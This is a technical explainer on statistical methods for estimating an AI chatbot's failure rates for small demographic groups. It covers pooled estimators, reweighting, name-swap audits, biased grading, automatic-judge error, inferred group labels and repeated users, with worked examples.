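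Zhang and colleagues propose a method that combines six cheap signals, including judge scores, comparisons with other models' answers and the model's stated confidence. It limits the weight of these signals when data are scarce. Its mean squared error was about a fifth of that from human grades alone. However, they scored all methods against a smoothed version of the true results, so the comparison does not capture any bias from smoothing across neighbouring difficulty levels or lengths.

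None of these studies tested rare failures. When failures are rare, the number of failures among the graded outputs matters more than the number of outputs graded. The table shows the chance that a random sample of graded outputs contains no failures.

| True failure rate | 27 grades | 40 grades | 200 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 14% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 3% | 44% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 76% | 67% | 13% |

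When all of a domain's grades agree, its estimated variance is zero. Kawano and colleagues left such domains out of the scoring. In their benchmark test, this removed on average fewer than one of the 34 task types per sample, but with a 1% failure rate and 27 grades per group, the same rule would remove about three quarters of the groups. They suggest that smoothing may be especially useful for rare outcomes. This is plausible, but the estimate for such a group would then come almost entirely from other groups and the judge.

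Even a good judge doesn't solve this problem, because the correction depends on finding the failures that the judge misses. Suppose the judge flags 8% of the group's conversations, and 1.7% of the unflagged ones are failures. These missed failures add about 1.6 points to the group's failure rate. A random sample of 40 grades has a 53% chance of including none of them. The evaluators would then have no sign that the judge misses anything in this group, and their interval would probably be too narrow. If the sample includes one, it adds 2.5 points to the untuned estimate. With 200 grades, the chance of seeing none falls to 4%.

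Evaluators can get a somewhat more precise estimate from the same number of grades by grading flagged conversations at a higher rate than unflagged ones. The estimate stays unbiased if they choose conversations at random within each set and weight each grade by the inverse of its chance of selection. In this example, the best split of 200 grades is about 48 flagged and 152 unflagged conversations, compared with 16 and 184 when both sets are graded at the same rate. This lowers the standard error from about 1.2 percentage points to 1.1. The gain is small because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 3,680 unflagged conversations, where failures are rare and the checker doesn't help locate them.

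## When groups bring different people and tasks

The LEADER trial randomly assigned patients to liraglutide or a placebo, so its 936 Asian patients form a small randomized trial of their own, and comparing the drug with the placebo among them is fair. Comparing Asian patients with other patients is an observational comparison, because a trial can't assign people a race, just as it can't assign them an age. The causal model that Qiu and colleagues use allows for this by letting group membership affect both a patient's features and the outcome.

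### What random assignment supplies

In a trial, the analyst knows the probability of assignment, so a wrong outcome regression does not bias TMLE-PR. Assignment is also independent of group and features, so both arms contain the same mix of people, apart from chance differences. Any gap between the group and everyone else cancels out of the treatment effect if it is the same size in both arms.

An ordinary evaluation set lacks the random assignment of a clinical trial. Users choose what to ask, and people in different groups may choose differently. The closest equivalent to an assignment probability is Π(W), the group's share of the cases with given features, which the analyst has to estimate. A single failure rate also has no second arm to subtract, so a difference in level between groups stays in the estimate. If the analyst grades a random sample of outputs, the probability that an output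 is graded is known, but the groups are no more alike.

How much these differences matter depends on what the evaluators want to claim. To report the group's failure rate, they need a representative sample of the group's cases but no data from other groups.

To borrow data from other groups, the estimators also need the AI to fail as often on other people's cases as on the group's at the same covariates W, or else a correct model of the difference. Wang, Levis and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient estimation of subgroup treatment effects using multi-source data*, state the condition formally for combining several trials or cohorts. For patients with the same features, the outcome under a given treatment must not depend on which source they came from. If the analyst wants only a treatment effect, it is enough that the difference between the two treatments does not depend on the source. Wang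 and colleagues call this condition "slightly weaker". The distinction matters a lot in an audit, because auditors are usually looking for a difference in failure rates between groups.

To say that group membership causes a gap, the evaluators would also have to account for every other difference between the people in the two groups and decide which of those differences are part of belonging to the group.

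### An example with different tasks

Suppose that in the running example, 160 of the small group's 200 conversations (80%) are medical, compared with 1,960 of everyone else's 9,800 (20%). The true failure rates are as follows.

| | Medical share | Failure rate, medical | Failure rate, other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 80% | 8% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Everyone else | 20% | 5% | 2% | 2.6% |
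| Everyone else, reweighted to the group's tasks | 80% | 5% | 2% | 4.4% |

The raw gap is 4.2 points. The analyst gives each medical conversation from outside the group a weight of 4 (0.8/0.2) and every other conversation from outside the group a weight of 0.25 (0.2/0.8). This raises everyone else's failure rate from 2.6% to 4.4%, so the difference in tasks accounts for 1.8 points of the gap. The remaining 2.4 points arise because the chatbot does worse on the group's medical questions than on other people's. Using 4.4% as the group's failure rate would underestimate it by 2.4 points and wrongly put the group under the company's 5% limit.

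The share of the gap attributed to tasks also depends on which group the analyst reweights. If the small group had everyone else's tasks, its failure rate would be 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.2%. That is 0.6 points above everyone else's rate, so the difference in tasks would account for the other 3.6 points of the gap. Both calculations are right. They differ because part of the gap comes from the combination of the group asking more medical questions and getting worse answers to them. Auditors who attribute 43% or 86% of a gap to tasks should therefore state whose tasks they used as the standard.

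Sampling error makes the remaining gap hard to detect. If the rates in the sample matched the true ones, the 95% interval would run from 0.7 to 7.7 points for the raw gap and from −1.2 to 6.0 for the remaining gap. The evaluators would find a significant disparity before reweighting and none afterwards, and might well conclude that the tasks explained it. A test at the 5% level would detect the remaining 2.4 points in only about a quarter of samples.

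A test set that researchers write themselves has a different problem, because they choose its mix of tasks. If half of the prompts were medical for every group, the chatbot would fail on 5.0% of the small group's prompts and 3.5% of everyone else's. Such a test is useful for comparing groups on the same mix of tasks, but 5.0% isn't the chatbot's failure rate for the small group's actual users.

### When a gap is to be expected

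*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem for models that predict an outcome, such as whether a patient will return to hospital. It shows that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness, because even the most accurate model possible will generally perform differently across groups whose data differ.

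For instance, suppose a hospital model predicts readmission using every patient's true risk. It will be wrong about half of the patients whose risk is 50%, and about one in 20 of those whose risk is 5%. If 40% of one group and 10% of another are at 50% risk, and everyone else is at 5%, the model's error rates will be 23% and 9.5%. With the same information about patients, no model could have a lower error rate for either group.

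Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs (diagrams of what influences what) to work out when such a gap would disappear in a like-for-like comparison. The table gives their results for models that don't use group membership.

| How the groups differ | What the analyst must hold equal to remove the gap |
|---|---|
| Their features differ, but the same features lead to the same outcomes (covariate shift) | The features |
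| The outcome, such as a disease, is more common in one group but looks the same in both (label shift) | The outcome |
| The same features lead to different outcomes (outcome shift), or the same disease looks different (presentation shift) | Neither is enough by itself |

Borrowing a failure rate is safe in situations like the first row, where cases with the same features turn out the same way. The medical questions example combines that situation with outcome shift, because the groups ask different questions and also get different results on the same kind of question.

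Pfohl and colleagues propose controlled evaluation to find out which situation applies. The analyst weights every case in the dataset by the probability that a case with its features comes from the group, takes the weighted average of the performance measure, and subtracts it from the group's own result. In the example, the weighted failure rate is 4.6%, slightly above 4.4% because the dataset includes the group's own conversations. The group's own rate is 6.8%, so the difference is 2.2 points.

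For a failure rate, that weighted average is the pooled rate that A-TMLE starts from, so the 2.2 points are the borrowing bias with the sign reversed. Controlled evaluation can therefore also test whether borrowing is safe. With 200 cases from the group, though, this test has the same low power as the comparison above, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that borrowing is safe.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. One model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and another predicted whether they had public health insurance. Differences in features accounted for much more of the performance gaps in the income task than in the insurance task, where they generally did not explain the gaps. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group. Both tasks used the same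 survey, so evidence that groups are alike for one outcome may not hold for another. An auditor who has checked that borrowing works for wrong answers would have to check again for another outcome, such as harmful advice.

A model can have a fault even when the controlled gap is zero. Suppose a chatbot fails on 30% of questions about a regional benefits scheme, whoever asks them, because its developers had little data on the scheme. If most of the people who ask are from one group, that group will have a high failure rate, but the gap will vanish once the analyst controls for topic. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish a gap like this, which better training might fix, from one that even the best model would have. They also assume that the data represent the people who will use the model. If a case's chance of being included depends on both its outcome and its group,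 the comparison can be misleading however much data there is.

Neither the raw gap of 4.2 points nor the remaining 2.4 measures the effect of belonging to the group. Members may write shorter messages, use an older version of the app or ask about rarer illnesses, and any of these could account for the 2.4 points. Controlling for more features would adjust for some of these differences, but it can also hide part of the group's disadvantage. If members ask a chatbot about their health because they find it hard to see a doctor, the extra medical questions are part of that disadvantage. A developer deciding what to repair might reasonably set aside the 1.8 points that adjustment removed, but an estimate of how often the chatbot fails the group's members should include them, because members experience the full 6.8% failure rate.

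### When nobody else writes the same way

Controlling for more features makes the remaining cases more comparable but leaves fewer of them. In the extreme case, nobody outside the group has the same features. This would happen if W recorded a dialect that only one group uses.

Pfohl and colleagues call this subgroup separability. When it holds, controlling for the features appears to explain any gap. If the chatbot fails in 20% of conversations in the dialect, the weighted average is also 20%, because it includes only the group's own conversations. The controlled gap is zero and the check looks reassuring, but the evaluators have compared the group with itself.

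Weak overlap also affects A-TMLE, which weights each case by Π(W) × Π(0|W) when it models the group's difference. This weight is 0.25 where half of the cases come from the group, and about 0.01 where 99% do. A-TMLE therefore estimates the difference mostly from the kinds of cases that both groups have.

Qiu and colleagues use BMI to illustrate when this helps and when it does harm, since few members of their simulated Asian subgroup have a high BMI. If subgroup membership makes little difference to outcomes at high BMI, A-TMLE can neglect those patients without harm, and its estimates vary less. If membership makes a large difference, A-TMLE may leave the resulting bias uncorrected.

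A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a platform randomizes conversations between two versions of its chatbot. Of the small group's 200 conversations, 180 are in a dialect no other group uses, and the rest are in standard English. The new version lowers the failure rate by 4 percentage points in standard English and has no effect in the dialect, so the group's true average effect is −0.4 points.

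If A-TMLE's model of the pooled effect contains only a constant, that constant will be about −3.9, because 9,820 of the 10,000 conversations are in standard English. The model of the group's difference learns only from the group's 20 conversations in standard English, where the new version helps the group as much as anyone else, so it makes no correction. The estimate stays at about −3.9, an improvement that most of the group never got.

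The 180 dialect conversations contain only a little evidence against this. The effect estimated from them alone has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so a lasso would probably leave a term for dialect out of the model. An analyst could force Π(W) into the model of the pooled effect to separate the dialect from standard English, but the estimate would then depend mainly on those 180 conversations and lose most of the gain from borrowing. TMLE-PR is safer here because its targeting step uses all of the group's conversations and a known assignment probability, though conversations from outside the group add very little information about the dialect.

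Before borrowing, evaluators should therefore check the estimated Π(W) for each of the group's cases and report how many are close to 1. They could then restrict the comparison to cases with good overlap. Pfohl and colleagues tested a similar method, which reweights two groups to the features they share, and got broadly similar results to those from their own method. But in the dialect example, restricting the comparison this way would leave out 90% of the group's conversations, including all those in which the chatbot might be misreading people.

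### Randomizing a name

Unlike a clinical trial, an AI evaluation can change the group that a case appears to come from. Evaluators take one prompt, vary only a sign of the user's or applicant's group, such as a name, and compare the answers. The tasks are then identical across groups, so overlap is perfect and no reweighting is needed. Because evaluators make the prompts themselves, they can also create as many cases for a small group as for any other.

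Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave every group the same profiles in hiring, lending and medical triage. In each field, they combined each of 12 nameless profiles with the same 40 names, which signalled one of four racial or ethnic groups and one of two genders. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and the gap between groups was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.2. That interval is a tenth as wide as the one for 14 failures in 200 conversations.

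One of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests shows how easily a difference in cases can return. When they reworded the instructions, the models seemed to treat applicants with Black names worse, with a difference of −0.32. But the two groups had received different applications in that test, and those with Black names had averaged 2.96 at baseline, compared with 3.39 for the other group. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the difference shrank to −0.01.

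Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, applied the method to descriptions of patients in pain that either stated race and sex or implied them with a name. They compared each patient with a reference patient, a white man with the same case, using the same random seed. In the larger of their two studies, which covered 24 configurations of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. The choice of model mattered far more, with the reference patient getting the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

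Their results are much more precise for pain scores than for prescriptions. Every difference in pain scores was within one point on a ten-point scale, but the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. Young and Matthews also recommend measuring how often a model changes its answer to the same prompt, since a difference no larger than that may be noise.

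These experiments do randomize the group, but only as it is presented to the model, so they measure the effect of the cue. In the example with medical questions, evaluators could swap the names in all 10,000 conversations and find that no answer changed. The chatbot would still fail in 6.8% of the small group's conversations and 2.6% of everyone else's, because the users' questions and wording are the same under both names. The election audit by Emmenegger and colleagues has the same limitation, because it kept the questions the same and changed only the information about the user's demographics or politics.

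The bias that evaluators measure depends on which cue they use to signal a person's group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements. They tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models on 14.8 million prompts asking for advice on health, salaries and the law. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. In 32.4% of cases, an audit with a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the one supported by the majority of cues. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares six cues and also finds that they lead to different disparities, and that bias is stronger when the cue is highly explicit.

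One reason is that models often fail to infer a user's group from a name. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99.3% of prompts that stated the user was Black, but for only 8.6% to 35.6% of those with names typical of Black Americans, depending on the list of names. If a model treats Black users differently only when it infers their race, and it infers their race from one name in five, a difference of 5 points will look like 1 point in a name test. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how well their models inferred users' groups from the names, so missed inferences could have reduced the differences they found.

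Dialect works differently because it changes the request itself. One of the smaller models, OLMo2-7B, never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. Its average outcomes differed by 4% to 8% from those for standard English. A chatbot can therefore serve a group worse without inferring that the user belongs to it. Tonneau and colleagues point out that whether such effects produce a disparity between real groups depends on how people in those groups write. Not all Black Americans use the dialect, and some people who use it aren't Black.

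Running the experiment on real requests brings it closer to what users experience. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) describes a method that uses a second language model to measure how a chatbot's answers vary with the user's name across a large set of real conversations. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, it covered 66 tasks, two genders and four racial and ethnic groups. OpenAI acknowledges there that not everyone shares their name and that other information probably affects the answers too.

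An evaluator interested in one small group could go further and measure the effect of wording using only that group's requests. The evaluator would rewrite the group's medical questions in standard English, have a speaker of the dialect check that the meaning is unchanged, and grade the answers to both versions. Comparing the grades would show how much of the remaining 2.4 points comes from wording. The evaluator would still estimate the group's failure rate from the answers to the original questions.

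## When grading and group labels differ between groups

Evaluators can have the right conversations and still get the wrong failure rate if answers are graded incorrectly or users are assigned to the wrong group. Evaluators control grading and group labeling in a test set, but on a live platform the grades often come from complaints or an automatic judge, and the group labels from what users volunteer or software infers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US government, and found that validated methods for this kind of monitoring are only beginning to appear.

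### Grading only what users flag

Suppose the platform grades only the conversations that users flag. The chatbot fails in 7% of conversations in each group, and users in both groups flag 2% of good answers. Users in the larger group flag 40% of failures, but users in the small group flag only 20%, perhaps because they expect poor service or doubt that complaining will help.

| | Small group | Everyone else |
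|---|---|---|
| Logged conversations | 4,000 | 196,000 |
| Failures | 280 | 13,720 |
| Flagged failures | 56 | 5,488 |
| Flagged good answers | 74 | 3,646 |
| Failures as a share of graded conversations | 43% | 60% |
| Known failures as a share of all conversations | 1.4% | 2.8% |

On both measures, the chatbot seems to serve the small group better, although it serves the two groups equally well.

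Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades under the name verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that settles a diagnosis. Machine learning researchers call it selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites evidence that evaluating a clinical model only on tested patients can substantially bias estimates of its performance. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) examines what happens when doctors test one group less often at the same level of risk and untested patients are recorded as healthy. Counting every unflagged conversation as a success, as in the last row of the table, is the same mistake.

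The share of failures among graded conversations can also mislead, because it depends on whose conversations get graded as well as on how often the AI fails. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) gives a hypothetical example in which every patient with symptoms gets a test, and 75% of Black patients' tests and 50% of white patients' tests come back positive. The rates differ because the two groups have different risks, but an analyst might wrongly conclude that doctors test Black patients only when they are very likely to be ill.

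Pooling can't correct the bias in the chatbot audit. TMLE-PR relies on random grading, but here failures in the small group are ten times as likely as good answers to be graded. Without features, TMLE-PR would estimate a failure rate of 43%, and borrowing data from everyone else would pull the estimate toward 60%. The interval would get narrower, but around an estimate far from the true rate of 7%.

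Some statistical corrections use outside knowledge or a model of who gets tested. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) uses the known prevalence of cancer to correct for selective testing. Without that constraint, the model wrongly learned that cancer risk falls at older ages, because risk does fall with age among the people who were tested. The corrected model suggested that Black and Asian women got fewer tests than their risk warranted, but both intervals included zero because the groups were small. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) presents a method that did well when testing was fairly common and the group with more disease was undertested. The method did worse than simpler ones when testing was very rare, as grading usually is on a large platform.

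Grading a random sample is a more dependable fix, and the evaluators can keep the grades they already have. In the small group, they have graded all 130 flagged conversations and found 56 failures. They then grade a random 200 of the other 3,870, where the true failure rate is 5.8%, and add the estimated number of failures there to the 56. The resulting failure rate for the group's 4,000 logged conversations has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, slightly lower than the 1.8 from grading 200 random conversations without using the existing grades.

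Public databases of AI incidents filter cases even more heavily. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five stages: someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report. If a group's cases were 80% as likely as other people's to get through each stage, they would be about a third as likely to reach the database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children and acknowledges that none includes a child's own account.

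Complaints can still support a conclusion if evaluators assume a limit on how much reporting differs between groups. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of reports with its share of users. Suppose a group files 1.75 times as many reports as its size would predict, and its members file at most 1.25 times as many reports per failure as the average user. The group's failure rate is then at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average. On real mortgage and vaccine side-effect data, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm.

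That test detects groups with too many reports, so it would miss the small group, which has 2% of the conversations but only 1.4% of the flags. The same formula can give a range for the group's failure rate. If the evaluators assume that the group files between 0.5 and 1.25 times as many reports per failure as average, its failure rate is between 0.56 and 1.41 times the average. With an average of 7%, the range is 3.9% to 9.9%. The average would have to come from a random sample.

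### A judge that misses more failures in one group

Now suppose an automatic judge grades every conversation. Its sensitivity is the share of failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes. If θ is the true failure rate, then

measured rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

If both groups have a true failure rate of 7% and the judge's specificity is 98% for both, a judge that detects 90% of failures for everyone else but only 60% for the small group gives measured failure rates of 8.2% for everyone else and 6.1% for the small group. The small group again appears better served.

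Differences of this size occur between languages. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested models that screen text for harm on hateful statements containing no slurs or profanity. PolyGuard missed 0.7% of these statements in English and 40% in romanised Hindi, while Qwen3Guard-8B missed 8.6% and 77.1%. More capable models were much better than a small one at telling hateful statements from harmless lookalikes in nine languages, but hardly better in Arabic or romanised Hindi, so upgrading the judge could widen the gap between groups. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software, and the screening models were built to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. But *CultureGuard* (2025) reports a similar gap for another model, which caught 70% of harmful prompts in English and 14% in Arabic.

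Government AI institutes from several countries compared a judge with human graders on chatbot answers in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that they disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four of the languages. The most common cause was answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information; the judge often accepted these answers. A disagreement rate doesn't separate missed failures from false alarms, so an evaluator can't use these figures to correct a failure rate.

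Researchers rarely check for such differences. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers in a major language-technology archive that mention automatic judges. Only 33 used one in multilingual settings or for languages with little training data, and the survey found a tendency to trust the judges too much. There is even less evidence about dialects and demographic groups within one language, which most audits need.

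If the evaluators know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can solve the equation for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the result, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the small group, this is (0.061 − 0.02)/0.58, or 7.0%. An evaluator who instead used the 90% sensitivity measured on everyone else would divide by 0.88 and get 4.6%, which is under the company's 5% limit and further from the true rate than the uncorrected 6.1%.

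Evaluators sometimes apply error rates measured on one kind of case to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's errors on comparisons that involved AI-written reviews and used them to correct its results for pairs of human reviews. The paper calls the assumption that these errors carry over "plausible but untested". *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a judge's error rates across AI models requires those rates to be the same for each model. Reusing them across demographic groups likewise requires them to be the same for each group.

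It is safest to get human grades from the group itself, but the Rogan–Gladen formula is an inefficient way to use them. A random sample of 200 would contain about 14 failures, too few to measure the judge's sensitivity well. The corrected rate would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 from the human grades alone and about 1.4 from prediction-powered inference with the same grades.

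With even fewer grades, the formula can give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in commercial use that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns people had identified. In one set of conversations, it reported no failures. According to the paper, such a result puts no limit on the true rate without human data.

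### When the human grades are wrong too

Everything so far treats human grades as the truth. If graders recognise every failure for most users but miss one in five for the small group, that group's true failure rate of 7% would be measured as 5.6%. Random grading, TMLE and prediction-powered inference would all be estimating 5.6%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) adds that human errors distort the judge's estimated sensitivity, because evaluators are measuring how often the judge agrees with people who may be wrong.

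Human graders can also err in the other direction. Sabadin and colleagues cite research by Sap and others in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive. Annotators labelled fewer of them offensive when told the writer's likely dialect. In a separate study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

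In medical imaging, researchers sometimes have both expert labels and cheaper ones, so they can check how the cheaper labels affect an audit. *False Confidence* (2026) audited a model that outlines the bones of the neck in scans. None of 63 tests found a significant difference between groups when the audit used expert labels, but 11 did when it used machine-made labels for the same predictions. For a model that outlines tumours, *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found that lower-quality labels made the gap between age groups look 40% larger than it was.

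Bad labels can also hide a gap. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) corrupted a growing share of the labels in a set of face images. At the highest levels of corruption, the measured gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. Evaluators therefore can't assume that bad labels will only overstate a gap. For a dialect group, the best available remedy is to have speakers of the dialect regrade a random part of the sample and to compare their grades with the originals.

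### Group labels that users volunteer or software infers

Most platforms don't know their users' race or ethnicity. Suppose that the true failure rates are 7% for the small group and 3% for everyone else, and that software guesses membership from names. It recognises 80% of the group's members and wrongly includes only 2% of other people. Because other people are 49 times as numerous, they still make up 55% of those with the label. The failure rate among labelled users is therefore

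0.45 × 7% + 0.55 × 3% = 4.8%

The gap between groups shrinks from 4.0 to 1.8 points, and the small group again falls below the 5% limit. More data would only make the 4.8% estimate more precise.

If the evaluators know how often the label is right, they can correct for the mixing by dividing the measured gap by about 0.45. Dividing also increases the sampling error. With 200 graded conversations from labelled users, the standard error of the group's failure rate is about 3.4 points, nearly twice what it would be with 200 from actual members.

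That correction assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to failures, which is doubtful when the label comes from the conversation itself. Suppose half of the group's conversations are in a dialect and fail 12% of the time, while the other half are in standard English and fail 2% of the time. The group's true failure rate is 7%, but if software recognises members only by their dialect, the estimate would be 12%. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that using inferred race makes each group's estimate a weighted mixture of several groups, which can hide a real disparity or create a false one. It recommends using such audits to look for problems, not as a definitive measure of discrimination.

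Many methods use a probability of group membership instead of a yes-or-no label. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which is common in the United States, estimates this probability from a person's surname and where they live. If a surname is 10 times as common inside the group as outside it, and members are 5 times as likely as others to live in a certain neighbourhood, a person with that surname who lives there has 50 times the usual odds of belonging to the group. If the group makes up 2% of users, that person's probability of belonging is about 50%. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) and *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) are both examples of this work.

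The simplest way to use these probabilities is to weight each conversation by its probability. This gives the right failure rate only if the AI fails equally often for members and nonmembers with the same surname and neighbourhood. If it fails 7% of the time for members and 3% for nonmembers, people with a 50% probability of membership contribute a rate of 5% instead of the members' 7%. The calculation is the same as the pooled rate that A-TMLE starts from, with surname and neighbourhood as the features, so it has the same borrowing bias. A-TMLE could subtract that bias only if the data identified the members.

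An evaluator who rejects the assumption can calculate bounds on the group's failure rate. If half the people in a category belong to the group and 5% of the category's conversations fail, the group's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how many of the failures were in its members' conversations. The bounds narrow as the probabilities of membership approach 0 or 1, but names and places rarely predict membership that well.

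Asking users which group they belong to avoids wrong guesses but misses those who don't answer. Suppose 30% of a group state their membership and have a failure rate of 5%, while the 70% who don't answer have a rate of about 7.9%. The group's overall rate is 7%, but evaluators would see only the 5%. They would have to follow up with a random sample of the users who didn't answer to discover the difference.

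### Several conversations from one person

Repeated users usually affect the standard error more than the estimate. If the small group's 200 conversations came from 40 people, some of whom have trouble with the chatbot again and again, the sample contains less information than 200 separate people would provide. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the usual correction:

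effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the average number of conversations per person and ρ is the correlation between two conversations by the same person. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size is 200/2.2, or about 91. The standard error rises from 1.8 to 2.7 points, and the wider 95% interval around 7% now runs from 1.8% to 12.2%.

The formula assumes that people have similar numbers of conversations. If one person had 50 of the 200 conversations and the other 39 people shared the rest equally, the effective sample size would be only about 38.

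Real logs can be this uneven. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public chat logs to measure whether users stop writing after a chatbot refuses a request. In the largest set of logs, 92.9% of the 36,410 conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. For GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals seemed to make users 8.2 points more likely to continue, with an interval from 6.0 to 10.3 when Kireyev treated conversations as independent. Grouping them by address made the standard error 6.55 times as large and widened the interval to between −5.9 and 22.2. The addresses averaged about three conversations each. If every address had exactly three, the standard error of a simple average could have grown by a factor of at most 1.7, so a few very active users probably account for most of the increase.

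Evaluators who know which conversations belong to the same person don't need to guess ρ. They can use the clustered standard error from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). For each pair of conversations by the same person, the evaluator multiplies the two deviations from the average and adds the product to the variance. If failures tend to cluster within the same person's conversations, these products are mostly positive and the standard error rises.

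This calculation becomes unreliable when there are few people. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors then tend to be too small, and that standard corrections help only partly. In simulations with clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

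The right standard error depends on which failure rate the evaluators want to estimate. If they draw 200 conversations at random from the group's 4,000 and want only the failure rate in that log, the ordinary standard error is right even if a few people wrote most of the log. If they want the rate for the group's future conversations, which other members may write, the uncertainty also depends on how many people wrote the sampled conversations. Outside data can't make up for having too few people, because it adds no members of the group. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi et al., 2026) describes mixed-effects models for repeated measurements on the same people, and warns that users' histories with AI systems are often sparse and selective.

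Splitting conversations into smaller units makes the problem worse. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) examined 11,639 pairs of turns from 202 conversations and found that treating turns as independent substantially increased false positives.

### What assumptions can bound and what needs new data

A sensitivity analysis replaces an unknown number with a plausible range and recalculates the result, as with the b-value for borrowing. The table shows this for the small group, whose true failure rate is 7% in every example. The ranges for the first three faults do not include sampling error.

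| Fault | What the evaluators see | What they assume | Result | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint-driven grading | 1.4% of flags from 2% of conversations | 0.5 to 1.25 times the average number of reports per failure; average failure rate 7% | 3.9% to 9.9% | Grades for a random sample of the group's unflagged conversations |
| Judge errors | Measured rate of 6.1% | Sensitivity 50% to 90%, specificity 97% to 99% | 3.5% to 10.3% | Reliable human grades for a random sample of the group's conversations |
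| Inferred membership | 4.8% among labelled users | 35% to 60% of them are members; errors unrelated to failure; everyone else at 3% | 6.0% to 8.1% | Stated membership for a random sample of users |
| Repeated users | 14 failures in 200 conversations from 40 people | Within-person correlation 0.1 to 0.5 | 7%, with a standard error of 2.1 to 3.1 points | Conversations from more people |

Only the range for inferred membership stays on one side of the company's 5% limit, and that range depends on the doubtful assumption that labelling errors are unrelated to failures. The range for the judge is wide partly because failures are rare. One extra false alarm per 100 good answers adds nearly a percentage point to the measured rate, so a small error in specificity matters about as much as a large one in sensitivity.

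Repeated users are the easiest fault to handle, because evaluators can measure how strongly one person's failures cluster if the log records who wrote what. One of the two collections that Kireyev used has no user identifiers, so an evaluator working with it would have to assume a range for ρ. The log contains nothing that could narrow the ranges for complaints and judges, so evaluators who can't defend the limits of those ranges need new grades.

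Inferred labels can make those data easier to collect even when they are too inaccurate to use in the estimate. To find 200 members of a group that makes up 2% of users, evaluators would have to ask about 10,000 people chosen at random. If they asked only users with the inferred label, 45% of whom are members, about 445 would be enough. They would still have to ask some unlabelled users, because the software misses a fifth of the group and those members may have a different failure rate. Only about one unlabelled user in 240 is a member, so finding them would take most of the effort.
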